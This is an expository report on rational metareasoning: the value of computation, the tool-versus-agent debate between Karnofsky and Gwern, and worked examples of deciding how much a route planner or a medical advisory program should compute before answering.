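# The value of computation and the case for tools that choose their own computations

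## What does it mean for a tool to choose its own computations?

Rational metareasoning is a theory of how a system with limited time and computing power should decide what to compute. Under this theory, a computation is worth doing only if it improves the eventual decision enough to justify the time and computing power it uses. Statisticians and economists began working on the underlying idea in the early 1950s, and computer scientists took it up later. It has become practically relevant again with language models that can reason for a few seconds or for many minutes before they answer.

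A route planner is a simple example of the problem. When a driver enters a destination, the program has to recommend a route, but a large city has far more possible routes than any program could check. The planner must therefore pick some to examine, such as those that use the motorway, the ring road or the back streets, and it must stop at some point. Suppose that after one second it has found a route that takes 41 minutes. Another second of search might find one that takes 38, or might find nothing better, and the driver has to wait in the meantime. The programmer could set a time limit in advance, the driver could end the search by pressing "go", or the planner could decide for itself on each trip when to stop. The dispute is over whether tools in general should work in this last way.

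### Tools and agents

The word "tool" took on a technical meaning when Holden Karnofsky (2012) contrasted it with "agent" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticizing a research organization that hoped to build a very powerful AI agent with carefully designed goals. The same day, a reader reposted the relevant part under the title *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The main example in that part is Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting to see another, or ignore the advice. The program isn't rewarded for getting its route accepted, so on Karnofsky's account nothing would lead it to trick anybody.

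In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then takes that action. A tool instead summarizes the calculation for its user, including the action's likely effects and which other actions scored well. Wherever programmers can separate these two steps, they can have the program display its results instead of acting on them. Karnofsky thought this was possible in most or all modern software. The program doesn't have to collect data itself, either. It can treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, recommend collecting some and explain why.

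A tool here is a system that returns information or recommendations and leaves action in the world to its user. An agent selects and carries out actions itself to achieve an objective.

The two-step description does not specify how the calculating is done. Taken literally, it requires a score for every available action, which is impractical when the actions are all the routes through a city, so some selection has to happen inside the calculation. The institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2008, writing in *Dreams of Friendliness* that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky quoted the passage and found it vague because it did not address ordinary software, which seems to calculate well in tool mode. Whether choosing computations gives a tool goals, in any sense worth worrying about, is a separate question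 from whether a tool works better when it chooses them.

The fullest reply to Karnofsky on that second matter came from Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of the essay makes an economic argument that people want to be at their destination, and good directions are only a substitute for that. The rest is about intelligence. An algorithm that can learn which actions to take in the world can also learn which data to study, which parts of an input to concentrate on, and "how long to keep computing on it". Some neural networks already run more steps on the hard parts of a problem and fewer on the easy parts, and Gwern expects them to need less computation for a given accuracy than networks that run a fixed number of steps. In an older example from statistics, researchers who analyse a trial's results as they arrive can often stop with a fraction of the sample that a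 fixed-size trial would need. Gwern concludes that tools gain from agency over their own computation, and adds a more general argument that an agent can always match a tool by declining to act.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from where each writer draws the line between tools and agents. Karnofsky draws it between displaying a plan and executing it. Gwern counts almost any choice as a bit of agency, even the choice of which part of an image to look at twice. A route planner that decides on its own to search another ten thousand junctions, then shows the driver a route and waits, is a tool by Karnofsky's test and partly an agent by Gwern's. Karnofsky's test is more useful here because a designer can give a system control over its computation without giving it control over outside actions. This report uses "self-directing tool" to mean a tool that selects its own computations while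 its user keeps control of outside actions.

Computing and acting are not always easy to separate. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies metareasoning to AI systems that operate a computer through its screen, where one call to a piece of software may both fetch information and click on something. The paper therefore counts calls and real interactions separately. The distinction is clearer for a route planner, because searching a map does not affect traffic. But Gwern points out that when enough drivers follow the planner's recommendations, they change the traffic it was predicting.

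### Reasoning about reasoning

Computer scientists divide the planner's work into two levels. The *object level* is the problem the user wants solved and the computations that work on it, such as adding up the lengths of road segments or predicting the traffic on a bridge. The *metalevel* is deciding which of those computations to run and when to stop. In *Metareasoning: A Manifesto*, reasoning controls action in the environment, and metareasoning controls the reasoning, including when to end it. De Sabbata and colleagues' *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes metareasoning as solving the problem of *how* to solve a problem. For example, a driver who must avoid a sudden obstacle should use quick intuition, while someone choosing a retirement investment should think slowly.

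The part of a system that makes metalevel decisions is the *metalevel controller*. A programmer may write it by hand, or it may be learned through training. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) trained one in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, and they illustrate its purpose with a robot that has to cross a radioactive area. The object-level algorithm plans a path. At each moment the controller either runs that algorithm for one more short period, with settings it also chooses, or has the robot take the next step of the best plan so far. Planning takes time, and time spent near a source means exposure, so the robot does best to pause and plan where radiation is low and then cross the dangerous stretches without stopping. They note that designers usually give such a robot one fixed planning time, and that it is hard to find one long enough for good decisions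 but short enough to limit exposure. The robot is an agent because it moves itself, but its metalevel problem would be much the same if it only radioed its plan to a human driver in the same spot.

*Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay's doctoral thesis, starts from two questions that apply equally to the robot and the route planner: which computations will best inform the decision, and how long to think before acting. A planner with one second left can use it to find a new route or to refine the traffic forecast for a route it already has, and these may differ a lot in value. This choice between computations is easy to overlook because people naturally talk about "thinking time".

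### What thinking costs

To compare a computation's benefit with the time and other resources it uses, we need a common scale. Decision theorists use *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is by the standards of whoever is deciding. Since outcomes are usually uncertain, they calculate an action's *expected utility* by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the driver cares only about travel time. The motorway takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 60 on the fifth, an average of 36. The back road always takes 38. The motorway has the higher expected utility, so the planner should recommend it by the classical standard of rationality.

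The classical standard of rationality ignores the computation needed to work out the best choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. To comply fully with the theory, somebody who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian make a similar complaint about chess programs that are rational only "in principle". Such a program eventually picks the correct move, but can take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to find it.

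Computation costs money for processors and electricity, and it takes up machine time that other users could have had. It also causes delay, and how much a delay matters depends on the situation. Two seconds matter more to a driver approaching an exit than to one still looking for the car keys. When a mobile robot plans, it also drains the battery it needs for moving. Suppose each computation subtracts a fixed positive amount from the value of the outcome. Hay and colleagues' *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that a policy that computes without limit, on average, then has a value of minus infinity, so the best policy stops with probability one.

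Herbert Simon and I. J. Good were among the first to bring the time and effort of deliberation into the theory of rational choice. In 1955 Simon, an economist, called for an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, which he soon named *bounded rationality*. His best-known proposal was *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that reaches a level set in advance as good enough. A satisficing planner with a threshold of 45 minutes would stop at the 41-minute route. Good, a statistician, kept the idea of maximizing but changed the quantity to be maximized. He had observed in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, and in 1971 he defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." A type II planner would keep searching after it found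 the 41-minute route for as long as further search could be expected to save the driver more time than it used. Russell and Subramanian picture this arrangement as two machines, an object-level machine that runs the computations and a metalevel machine that controls it. Rational metareasoning grew out of Good's version, and its central quantity, the value of computation, makes the expected saving from further search precise.

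### A weak claim and a strong one

"A tool should choose its own computations" can mean two quite different things.

The weak claim is that the amount or kind of computation should depend on the input. Few people would dispute it, and a lot of ordinary software already works this way. A textbook shortest-path search spreads outward from the starting point and stops when it reaches the destination, so a trip across town takes less computation than a trip across the country. The program follows a stopping rule written in advance and doesn't weigh up how much to compute. A designer could get a cruder version of the same effect by allowing one second of search for trips under ten kilometres and five seconds for anything longer.

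The strong claim is that the tool should estimate the value of further computations while it is working on the problem, and use those estimates to choose what to compute. This is *runtime metareasoning*. Eric Horvitz's dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, describes an early example called Protos. Protos inferred the probabilities of competing hypotheses from a network of expert knowledge. As it refined those probabilities, it used information about its own progress to identify the ideal time to stop and act. Horvitz found that it can be useful to spend part of the limited reasoning time on deciding how best to solve the decision problem. The controller that Budd and colleagues trained also falls under the strong claim, although most of its computation happens during training. It learns roughly how valuable more planning is in different situations, and at run time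 it only has to apply what it has learned, which takes little computation.

Evidence for the weak claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for the strong one. In the sequential trial in Gwern's essay, the number of observations depends on the data, but the statisticians can write the stopping rule before the first observation. The neural networks that vary their number of steps are harder to classify, because they have learned when to halt, and that may or may not involve estimating value. These examples show that uniform computation is wasteful, but not how much a tool gains by working out the value of its next step as it goes.

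Neither claim implies that tools should compute more. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* says that more computation is "not an objective in itself", and a planner that chose its computations well would often stop sooner than one with a fixed limit.

### The argument for self-direction

The case for the strong claim can now be set out in a few lines.

1. Computation costs something, in money, machine time or delay.
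2. The value of a given computation varies from one input to the next.
3. The tool is better placed than its designer or its user to see that variation, because the tool is what is working on the input.
4. Therefore the tool should choose its own computations.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny, and together they nearly establish the weak claim. If computation uses resources and its value varies, any fixed amount will be too much for some trips and too little for others. But neither premise establishes who or what should adjust the amount, which could be a rule in the code or an impatient driver.

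The argument needs premise 3 to reach the strong claim, but the premise is only partly true. During a search, the planner has information that nobody else has, such as that the last thousand junctions produced no improvement or that its two best routes depend on the same bridge. However, the designer may have records of millions of earlier searches and time to study them. The driver knows whether there is a plane to catch, which changes how much a minute matters and can't be learned by searching the map. Whether the planner's information matters more than the designer's or the driver's presumably differs from tool to tool.

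The premises also don't establish the conclusion, because choosing is itself a computation. Budd and colleagues point out that metareasoning has a negative net effect unless it takes less effort than it saves. Russell and Subramanian write that the metalevel problem is often more difficult than the object-level one. A planner that takes two seconds to work out whether one more second of search is worthwhile has already wasted the driver's time. So the argument needs a further premise, that the tool can choose well enough, and with little enough computation, to produce a net benefit. Whether there is a net benefit also depends on what is counted. The driver counts minutes and the company that runs the planner counts server costs, so a planner that stops at the right moment for one of them may well stop at the wrong moment for the other.

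## How is the value of a computation defined?

The value of computation grew out of the value of information, which Ronald Howard defined in 1966 for people who can pay to learn something before they decide. Howard's measure compares how well a person can expect to do when choosing with the information and without it. James Matheson extended the idea to computation in 1968. *Selecting Computations* traces the theory to Howard's and Matheson's papers and to I. J. Good, who independently proposed in 1968 that a chess program could control its search in the same way.

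### From information to computation

The driver in the earlier example prefers the motorway, which averages 36 minutes (30 on four days out of five, 60 on the fifth), to the back road, which always takes 38. If the driver learns before leaving whether the motorway will be slow, they can take it on the good days and the back road on the bad ones, for an average of 31.6 minutes. The information is therefore worth 4.4 minutes. If it takes one minute to get, the driver still saves 3.4 minutes on average.

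If the back road takes 65 minutes instead, the same information is worth nothing for choosing a route, because the driver will take the motorway whatever the information turns out to be. It might still help with another decision, such as what arrival time to give a friend.

Matheson's extension covers the case where the planner already has the sensor readings from the motorway and only needs to work out what they imply. Running a forecast then serves the same purpose as asking somebody about the traffic, and it is likewise worth doing only if at least one of its possible results would change the decision. Leaving aside the time and resources it takes, a careful reasoner never expects a computation to make its decision worse, because it can always ignore the result.

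Treating computation as a kind of information raises a difficulty, though. Unlike a traffic report, which adds to what the planner knows, a forecast only derives what its data already imply. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, turns this into a proof that calculating is never worthwhile. An agent can go left, go right, or first calculate which is better, at a small loss of utility. Calculating ends in going left or right, so its expected utility is an average of the two, minus that loss, and at least one of the direct options must be better.

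The proof assumes that the calculation's recommendation is statistically independent of the state of the world, which seems reasonable because the recommendation depends only on the agent's own probabilities and utilities. But in standard probability theory, an agent with those probabilities also knows everything that follows from them, including what the calculation would recommend. Schwarz concludes that perfect Bayesian agents "never calculate anything, because they already know the result".

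The theory of metareasoning avoids this conclusion by treating the result of an unfinished computation as uncertain and as correlated with how good the options are. For example, earlier runs of the planner may have shown that one forecast in five is bad, and that a bad forecast usually means a slow motorway. Schwarz's independence assumption then fails, and calculating can be worthwhile. But the planner is no longer a perfect reasoner, and Schwarz doubts that maximizing expected utility is clearly the right standard for an imperfect one. That seems to me a gap in the foundations, but we can still estimate from past runs how often a forecast changes the route and how much time the change saves.

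### The ventilator decision

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, call their measure the *expected value of computation*, or EVC. It is the change in overall utility that a program can expect from spending more resources on a problem. In many cases overall utility has two parts. *Object-level utility* is the value of the result itself, such as how nearly sorted a file is or how good a recommendation is. *Inference-related cost* is the harm done by the process of computing, including delay and the use of memory. If the two parts simply add up, then

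EVC = (expected object-level utility after computing − object-level utility now) − (inference-related cost after computing − inference-related cost now).

EVC is the expected gain in the quality of the result minus the rise in cost. The gain has to be an expectation because the result of a computation is unknown until the program runs it.

The main example comes from intensive care and formed part of the work on Protos. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure, and the program has to decide whether to recommend a mechanical ventilator. If she is put on one she doesn't need, she may take a long time to come off it, with a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. If she needs one and doesn't get it at once, she runs a high risk of cardiac arrest. The program only gives advice, but it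 decides for itself how long to compute, so it is a self-directing tool.

There are four possible outcomes. The paper leaves their utilities as symbols, so the numbers here are invented for illustration.

| | Respiratory failure | Mild distress |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 60 | 80 |
| No ventilator | 0 | 100 |

A ventilator loses 20 points if the patient doesn't need it and gains 60 if the patient does. The program should therefore recommend one when the probability of respiratory failure is above 20 / (20 + 60), or 0.25. Horvitz and colleagues call this threshold *p*\*.

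All this takes the four utilities as given, and whose utilities they should be is a separate question. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) considers agents that are also unsure how to value their own options and must choose between acting on their current valuations and stopping to refine them.

The program gets the probability of failure from a *belief network*, a model that links medical findings to the states of the body that might explain them. The network used in the tests had 37 variables. The time needed for exact calculation in such networks can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so for a while the program has only a rough estimate of the final probability. Suppose it assigns equal chances to a final value of 0.1 and one of 0.5. If it has to advise immediately, it should use the average, 0.3. That is above the threshold, so it recommends the ventilator, with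 an expected utility of 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 80 = 74.

Suppose the program could finish the calculation instantly. If the answer was 0.1, it would advise against the ventilator, for an expected utility of 90. If the answer was 0.5, it would advise in favour, for an expected utility of 70. The average is 80, which is 6 points better than advising now. Horvitz and colleagues call this gain the *expected value of perfect computation*. It is the most the program could gain from any amount of computation, because real computation also takes time.

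Perfect computation is different from perfect information, because even after finishing, the program may be only 50% sure that the patient is in respiratory failure. If it could learn her true condition, its advice would have an expected utility of 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100 = 88, a gain of 14 points. Of those 14 points, 8 would require new evidence, such as another test, because no computation on the existing evidence could gain them.

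Delay can also lower the EVC. The longer a patient has been in respiratory failure, the less a ventilator helps, until treating her is no better than leaving her untreated. Horvitz and colleagues assume that waiting does no harm to a patient who doesn't need the ventilator. Suppose that by the time the calculation finishes, the utility of treating respiratory failure has dropped from 60 to 50. The average over the two possible answers is then 77.5 instead of 80, so the EVC is 3.5 and the program should keep computing. If the utility drops to 30, the average is 72.5 and the EVC is −1.5, so the program should recommend the ventilator immediately. The EVC is zero if the utility drops to 36.

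Delay also moves the threshold. When a timely ventilator is worth only 30 points to a patient who needs it, *p*\* rises to 0.4, and a probability of 0.3 no longer justifies treatment.

The program can also compute for a while and then advise before the calculation is finished. The tests used an algorithm that split one typical calculation into 144 smaller problems, each taking about 12 seconds on a computer of the time. Solving them all would have taken nearly half an hour. After each one, the algorithm could give an upper and a lower bound on the final probability, and in a typical case the gap between the bounds halved roughly every 36 seconds.

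The program could use this regularity to predict how much the bounds would narrow with more computing. It didn't know where the final answer would fall, so it treated every value between the bounds as equally likely. From this assumption and the expected narrowing, it calculated the EVC of computing for a little longer. If the EVC was positive, it computed for that long and checked again. It stopped once no further amount of computing had a positive EVC.

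After 72 seconds, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability was about a quarter. Bounds of 0.30 and 0.55, for example, would leave the diagnosis very uncertain, but both are above a threshold of 0.25, so more computing couldn't change the advice. In sample calculations, Horvitz and colleagues found that the decision could be settled well before the probability was. They described the results as preliminary, and they tested the program's behaviour with estimated utilities and no real patients.

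### Russell and Wefald's definition

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar measure while working on programs that play games, and applied it to Othello in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). Schut and Wooldridge set out the general version in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*. At every moment the program has a default action, the one it would take if it stopped thinking now. The net value of a computation is the utility of the situation after running it, minus the utility of taking the default action immediately. The program keeps running the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation has a positive expected net value, and then takes its default action.

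A computation directly affects the outside world only by taking time, so its benefit has to come from the action that eventually follows. If the program acts immediately afterwards, the benefit is the utility of that action. If the program might keep computing, its designer has to consider each possible continuation, how likely it is, and which action it would lead to. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the modern form of the definition, in which the value of computation (VOC) is the expected improvement in the decision from running the computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

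The words "continuing optimally" matter because a computation's value can depend on the ones that follow it. In one of their examples, an emergency manager uses simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that needs it is very harmful, so one reassuring simulation may not be enough to justify leaving people where they are, while two or more might be. A myopic policy would assign the first simulation no value because it ignores how that simulation makes the second one useful. Callaway and colleagues point out that the improvement must lie between the gain from stopping right after this computation and the gain from perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate.

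Russell and Wefald compare the new choice with the old one using the estimates made after the computation. Suppose the planner's default is the motorway, at an estimated 36 minutes, and it runs a perfect traffic forecast. On a good day the estimate falls by 6 minutes to 30, but the driver gains nothing, because he was going to take the motorway anyway. On a bad day the forecast puts the motorway at 60 minutes, and the planner switches to the back road at 38. The computation has then saved the driver 22 minutes, even though the trip is 2 minutes longer than the original estimate.

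The comparison has to be between the new choice and the old default, with both judged on what the planner knows *after* the computation. In symbols, if *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>n</sub> are the later estimates of the available actions and *u*<sub>α</sub> is the later estimate of the old default, then

expected benefit = E[max(*u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>n</sub>)] − E[*u*<sub>α</sub>].

For the driver, this is 22 minutes on one day in five, or 4.4 minutes on average, the same as the value of information calculated earlier. The cruder before-and-after comparison also averages 4.4 minutes (a gain of 6 on four days and a loss of 2 on the fifth), but the two agree only because the planner's original estimate was right on average. If a program's estimates tend to become more optimistic as it searches, the cruder method counts that drift as a benefit of searching. Judging both actions by the later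 estimates removes any drift that affects them equally.

To get from this benefit to a net value, the program has to subtract the cost of time. It would be convenient to have a single price per second, whatever the program ends up recommending. Schut and Wooldridge explain when this is legitimate. The delay must reduce the utility of every action by the same amount, so that waiting never changes which one is best. The loss must also depend only on how long the computation takes. Under these conditions,

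net value = expected benefit − time cost of a computation of that length.

A driver who hasn't left home roughly meets these conditions, because a minute spent waiting for the planner adds a minute to the journey by any route. The conditions fail if commuters are about to fill the motorway, or if the car is already moving and will pass the exit before the search ends. They also fail in the ventilator example, where delay harms only a patient who needs the ventilator and gets it late. A single penalty per second can't represent that, so the program has to include the delay in the utilities of the individual outcomes, as Horvitz and colleagues did.

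When the cost of time can be separated, the benefit often has a simple form. Take a game program that is considering whether to look further into a move other than its current favourite. Let α be the estimated value of the favourite and *p*(*x*) the probability density of the other move's new estimate *x*. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the expected benefit as

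∫<sub>α</sub><sup>∞</sup> *p*(*x*)(*x* − α) d*x*.

The integral starts at α because the program will change its move only if another move's new estimate is higher than α, and each such result is worth the amount by which it exceeds α. When the program looks further into its current best move, the useful results are those that lower that move's estimate below the second-best move's.

The benefit of a computation can be zero. Suppose the program has found one reply by the opponent that makes a move clearly worse than the favourite. Looking at the opponent's other replies can only make the move look worse, so examining them has no benefit, however little time it takes. Russell calls such positions irrelevant and derives tests that let a program skip them.

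### Deciding when each computation costs the same

*Selecting Computations* turns these ideas into a mathematical problem with an exact solution, the *metalevel decision problem*. A decision maker has several options of uncertain utility and a set of computations that provide evidence about them. The state of the problem is the list of results so far. In each state the decision maker can either run another computation, at a fixed cost *c*, or stop. Stopping pays the highest expected utility that any option has, given the results so far. So the value of a policy is

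E[utility estimate of the best option on stopping − *c* × number of computations].

The fixed cost is a simplification, and it fits the case where the cost of time is separable.

Choosing computations resembles a gambler's choice between slot machines, which statisticians call a *bandit problem*, and some well-known search programs treat it as one. *Selecting Computations* argues that this is a mistake, because a gambler loses money by trying a bad machine, while simulating a bad route takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit methods therefore simulate unpromising options too rarely. They also have no rule for when to stop and act, because their designers assumed an endless sequence of trials.

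Suppose a planner is choosing between two routes to an airport, and the outcome is worth 1 if the driver catches a flight and 0 if not. Route A succeeds half the time, so its utility is 0.5. Route B succeeds at an unknown rate, and the planner considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, so its estimate for B is also 0.5. The planner can simulate a trip along B, and each simulation succeeds with B's true probability.

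After *s* successes in *n* simulations, the estimate for B is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), so one simulation will move it to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability. If the estimate rises, the planner recommends B, with a utility of 0.667, and if it falls, the planner recommends A, with a utility of 0.5. The best choice is then worth 0.583 on average, compared with 0.5 without the simulation, so the gain is 1/12, or about 0.083. The simulation is worth running if the utility lost by running it, *c*, is less than this gain. For example, if the delay reduces the driver's chance of catching the flight by one percentage point, *c* is 0.01 and the planner should run the simulation.

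Suppose the first simulation succeeded, so the planner's estimate for B is 2/3. A second simulation would raise the estimate to 3/4 or lower it to 1/2. The planner would still recommend B in the first case, and the routes would be tied in the second, so the second simulation has no benefit on its own. But if the second and third simulations both failed, the estimate would fall to 2/5, and the planner would gain 0.1 by switching to A. The chance of that is 1 in 6, so the average gain is about 0.017. The planner needs the third simulation only if the second fails, which happens one time in three, so the expected cost is 1.33*c*. At a cost of 0.01 per simulation, this is about 0.013, which is less than the average gain, so it is worth continuing. By symmetry, the same is true if the first simulation failed.

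The value of a computation also depends on options that the computation gives no information about. *Selecting Computations* gives an example with three options. The first is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, with equal chances, and the second either 0.25 or 1.75. The third has a known value. The decision maker can learn the exact value of the first option, which subtracts 0.2 from the value they end up with, and of the second, which subtracts another 0.2.

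If the third option's known value is 0, it is best to check the first option. The second has an average of 1 and is already the favourite, and even at its worst it beats the averages of the other two, so checking it alone can't change the decision. If the known value is 1, it is best to check the second option instead, because it would now lose to the third if it were worth only 0.25, and checking it would reveal this. The best-known solution to the bandit problem gives each option a fixed score by looking only at that option. A designer can't score computations this way, because the best check here depends on the value of an option that neither check concerns.

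### A limit on worthwhile computation

However complicated the problem, there is a limit to how much computing can pay. *Selecting Computations* proves that under the optimal policy

expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / *c*.

Computation can at best reveal the true utility of every option, so its expected benefit can't exceed the value of perfect information. The optimal policy does at least as well as stopping immediately, because stopping is always allowed, so the expected cost of its computations can't exceed their expected benefit. Dividing the value of perfect information by the cost of one computation therefore gives an upper limit on the expected number of computations.

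In the airport example, perfect information could mean knowing whether B would succeed on this particular trip, which is worth 1/4. At a cost of 0.01 per simulation, this limits the average number of simulations to 25. But simulations can reveal only B's success *rate*, which is worth 1/8 to know, so the limit tightens to 12.5. As with the ventilator, some of the uncertainty remains however long the planner thinks. For this problem, *Selecting Computations* also proves a hard maximum of 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, which is 22 at a cost of 0.01. At a cost of 1/12 the maximum is zero, which matches the calculation for a single simulation.

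Other problems have no such maximum. Suppose the planner knows that B's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal chances. Its beliefs then depend only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. Whenever the two are equal, the planner has the same beliefs and choices as it did at the start, so if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too, even after a hundred that cancelled each other out. Longer runs are less and less likely, but there is no limit on how long they can be.

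This example shows that a sensible decision maker should sometimes spend more time on a decision than the decision is worth, because the time already spent can't be recovered and only the value of the next computation matters. The theorem limits the average over many trips, so on a particular trip a planner that follows the optimal policy may still keep the driver waiting longer than the choice of route could justify. A driver who can't accept that risk needs a deadline. The theory can include one by adding the time already used to the state, but this changes the planner's problem to one in which the value of a simulation also depends on how many simulations are left.

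## When does cost pressure favour a tool that decides for itself how much to compute?

A tool that weighs each computation has to do better than a simpler tool that gives every input the same amount of computation. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* offers a "trivial proof" that extra freedom can't hurt. An agent can choose to only communicate, which turns it into a tool, so it does at least as well as the tool and can do better where actions help.

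The same reasoning works for computation inside a tool. Suppose one route planner searches for exactly five seconds on every trip, and another may search for as long as it likes. The second planner could also search for five seconds on every trip. The fixed policies are therefore a subset of the policies available to a planner that can vary its computation, and the best policy in the larger set can't be worse than the best in the subset:

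max<sub>all policies</sub> *V*(π) ≥ max<sub>fixed budgets</sub> *V*(π),

where *V*(π) is the value of policy π before the cost of deciding.

This compares the best policy in each set, but a designer who builds an adaptive planner gets one particular policy, which may not be the best. That policy is sure to match the best fixed budget only if choosing takes no computation, the planner has had enough experience to learn when varying its computation helps, and its estimates are correct. On the second assumption, Gwern says the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where actions are useless, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. Gwern also admits that the extra flexibility makes systems harder to build and can make them much more expensive to train. The third assumption matters because a controller that acts on bad estimates can do worse than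 a fixed budget, which uses no estimates at run time.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the argument doesn't establish how large the gain is. The gain could be zero, because "at least as good" includes "exactly as good". Gwern concedes that somebody could accept the proof and still think tools and agents are equally intelligent.

### Easy and hard inputs

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a missing answer is worth 0, and each unit of computation subtracts 0.05. The tool can solve half of its inputs with 1 unit. The other half need 10 units, and the tool produces no answer if it stops earlier.

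With a fixed budget of 1 unit, the tool solves only the easy inputs and scores 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 on average. With a fixed budget of 10 units, it solves every input but loses 0.50 to computation each time, so it scores 0.50. A tool that always used the right amount would score 0.95 on easy inputs and 0.50 on hard ones, an average of 0.725. That is 0.225 more than the better fixed budget, which is equivalent to 4.5 units of computation per input. The tool therefore comes out ahead only if deciding how much to compute uses less than 4.5 units per input on average.

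Suppose the tool uses a classifier that labels each input easy or hard and is wrong at rate *e* for both kinds. When it mistakes an easy input for a hard one, the tool wastes 9 units of compute and loses 0.45. When it mistakes a hard input for an easy one, it uses compute worth 0.05 and gets nothing, instead of a net gain of 0.50, so it loses 0.55. Since both kinds are equally common, the average loss is 0.5*e*. Adapting stops being worthwhile at *e* = 0.45, even if classification uses no compute.

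A classifier that uses no computation therefore only has to be right more than 55% of the time. That threshold rises quickly as the classifier uses more computation, to 75% at 2 units per input and 95% at 4 units.

The benefit of adaptation also depends on the mix of inputs. If 90% of them are easy, a fixed budget of 1 unit yields 0.85, and perfect adaptation adds only 0.055, equivalent to about one unit of computation. If all the inputs are alike, adaptation adds nothing, and any computation the tool uses to decide is wasted.

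A tool that can recognize a right answer doesn't need a classifier. It can use 1 unit on every input, stop if that solves it, and otherwise use the other 9. This also earns 0.725. The tool predicts nothing and follows a rule that its designer wrote in advance, so the gain comes entirely from input-dependent computation, not from runtime metareasoning.

In the example, the value of adaptation does not simply rise with the price of computation. The table gives average earnings at different prices for the best fixed budget and for two adaptive tools. One tool tries 1 unit and then decides whether to continue. The other has free advance information about which inputs are hard.

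| Price of a unit | Best fixed budget | Tries 1 unit, then decides | Knows in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

When computation is almost free, spending 10 units on every input wastes little, so adapting gains little. The gain rises with the price per unit and peaks at 0.25 when the price is about 0.056, where the best fixed budget drops from 10 units to 1. Above that price the gain shrinks, because solving the hard inputs brings less net benefit. Above about 0.11, finishing a hard input isn't worthwhile even after the first unit has been spent, so a tool that discovers difficulty only by trying gives every input 1 unit and stops, as the fixed budget does. Knowing the difficulty in advance still helps, because the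 tool can then skip the hard inputs altogether.

Letting a tool decide for itself how much to compute is worthwhile when the gain from perfect adaptation is larger than the loss from mistakes plus the computation spent deciding. This requires that inputs differ in how much computation they need, and that the tool can predict those differences, or detect them while it works, with little extra computation.

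### How much inputs differ

Researchers have measured the first condition for programs that solve logic and scheduling problems. Different solvers do well on different inputs, so a selector can examine each input and choose a solver for it. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) compares the single best solver with an imaginary selector that always chooses correctly and takes no time. The perfect selector was 1.02 to 413 times better, depending on the collection of problems. The factor was at least 10 in every collection that scored running time. It was under 2 in the three that scored solution quality, where a designer could have used one solver for everything and lost little.

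Theorists study a similar ratio, the *adaptivity gap*, which compares the best policy that reacts to what it observes with the best policy that fixes everything in advance. Brian Dean, Michel Goemans and Jan Vondrák introduced it for the problem of scheduling jobs before a deadline, where each job's value is known but its duration is known only once it finishes. They proved that the best fixed order of jobs always achieves at least a constant fraction of what the best adaptive policy achieves.

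That guarantee fails once jobs cost something to run. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) adds a cost that the decision maker incurs on starting a job, before learning how long it takes. The paper's example is a researcher with a to-do list on the day of a submission deadline. If an early task runs long, the later ones may no longer fit, but a researcher who sticks to the morning's schedule still puts effort into them. When a job's profit is small compared with its cost, a few wasted efforts can cancel the profit from many successes.

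Barak and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the advantage of the best adaptive policy over the best fixed order grows in proportion to the largest ratio of cost to profit among the jobs. This is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that cost pressure favours adaptation, and it applies to any tool whose computations have uncertain running times and small expected profits.

However, a little adaptivity is often enough. If the researcher keeps a fixed order but may stop early, the worst-case gap grows only with the square root of α. If they may also skip a job whenever the remaining time is below that job's threshold, the gap is again at most a constant. The researcher can work out the order and the thresholds in advance, and then needs to check only the time remaining at run time.

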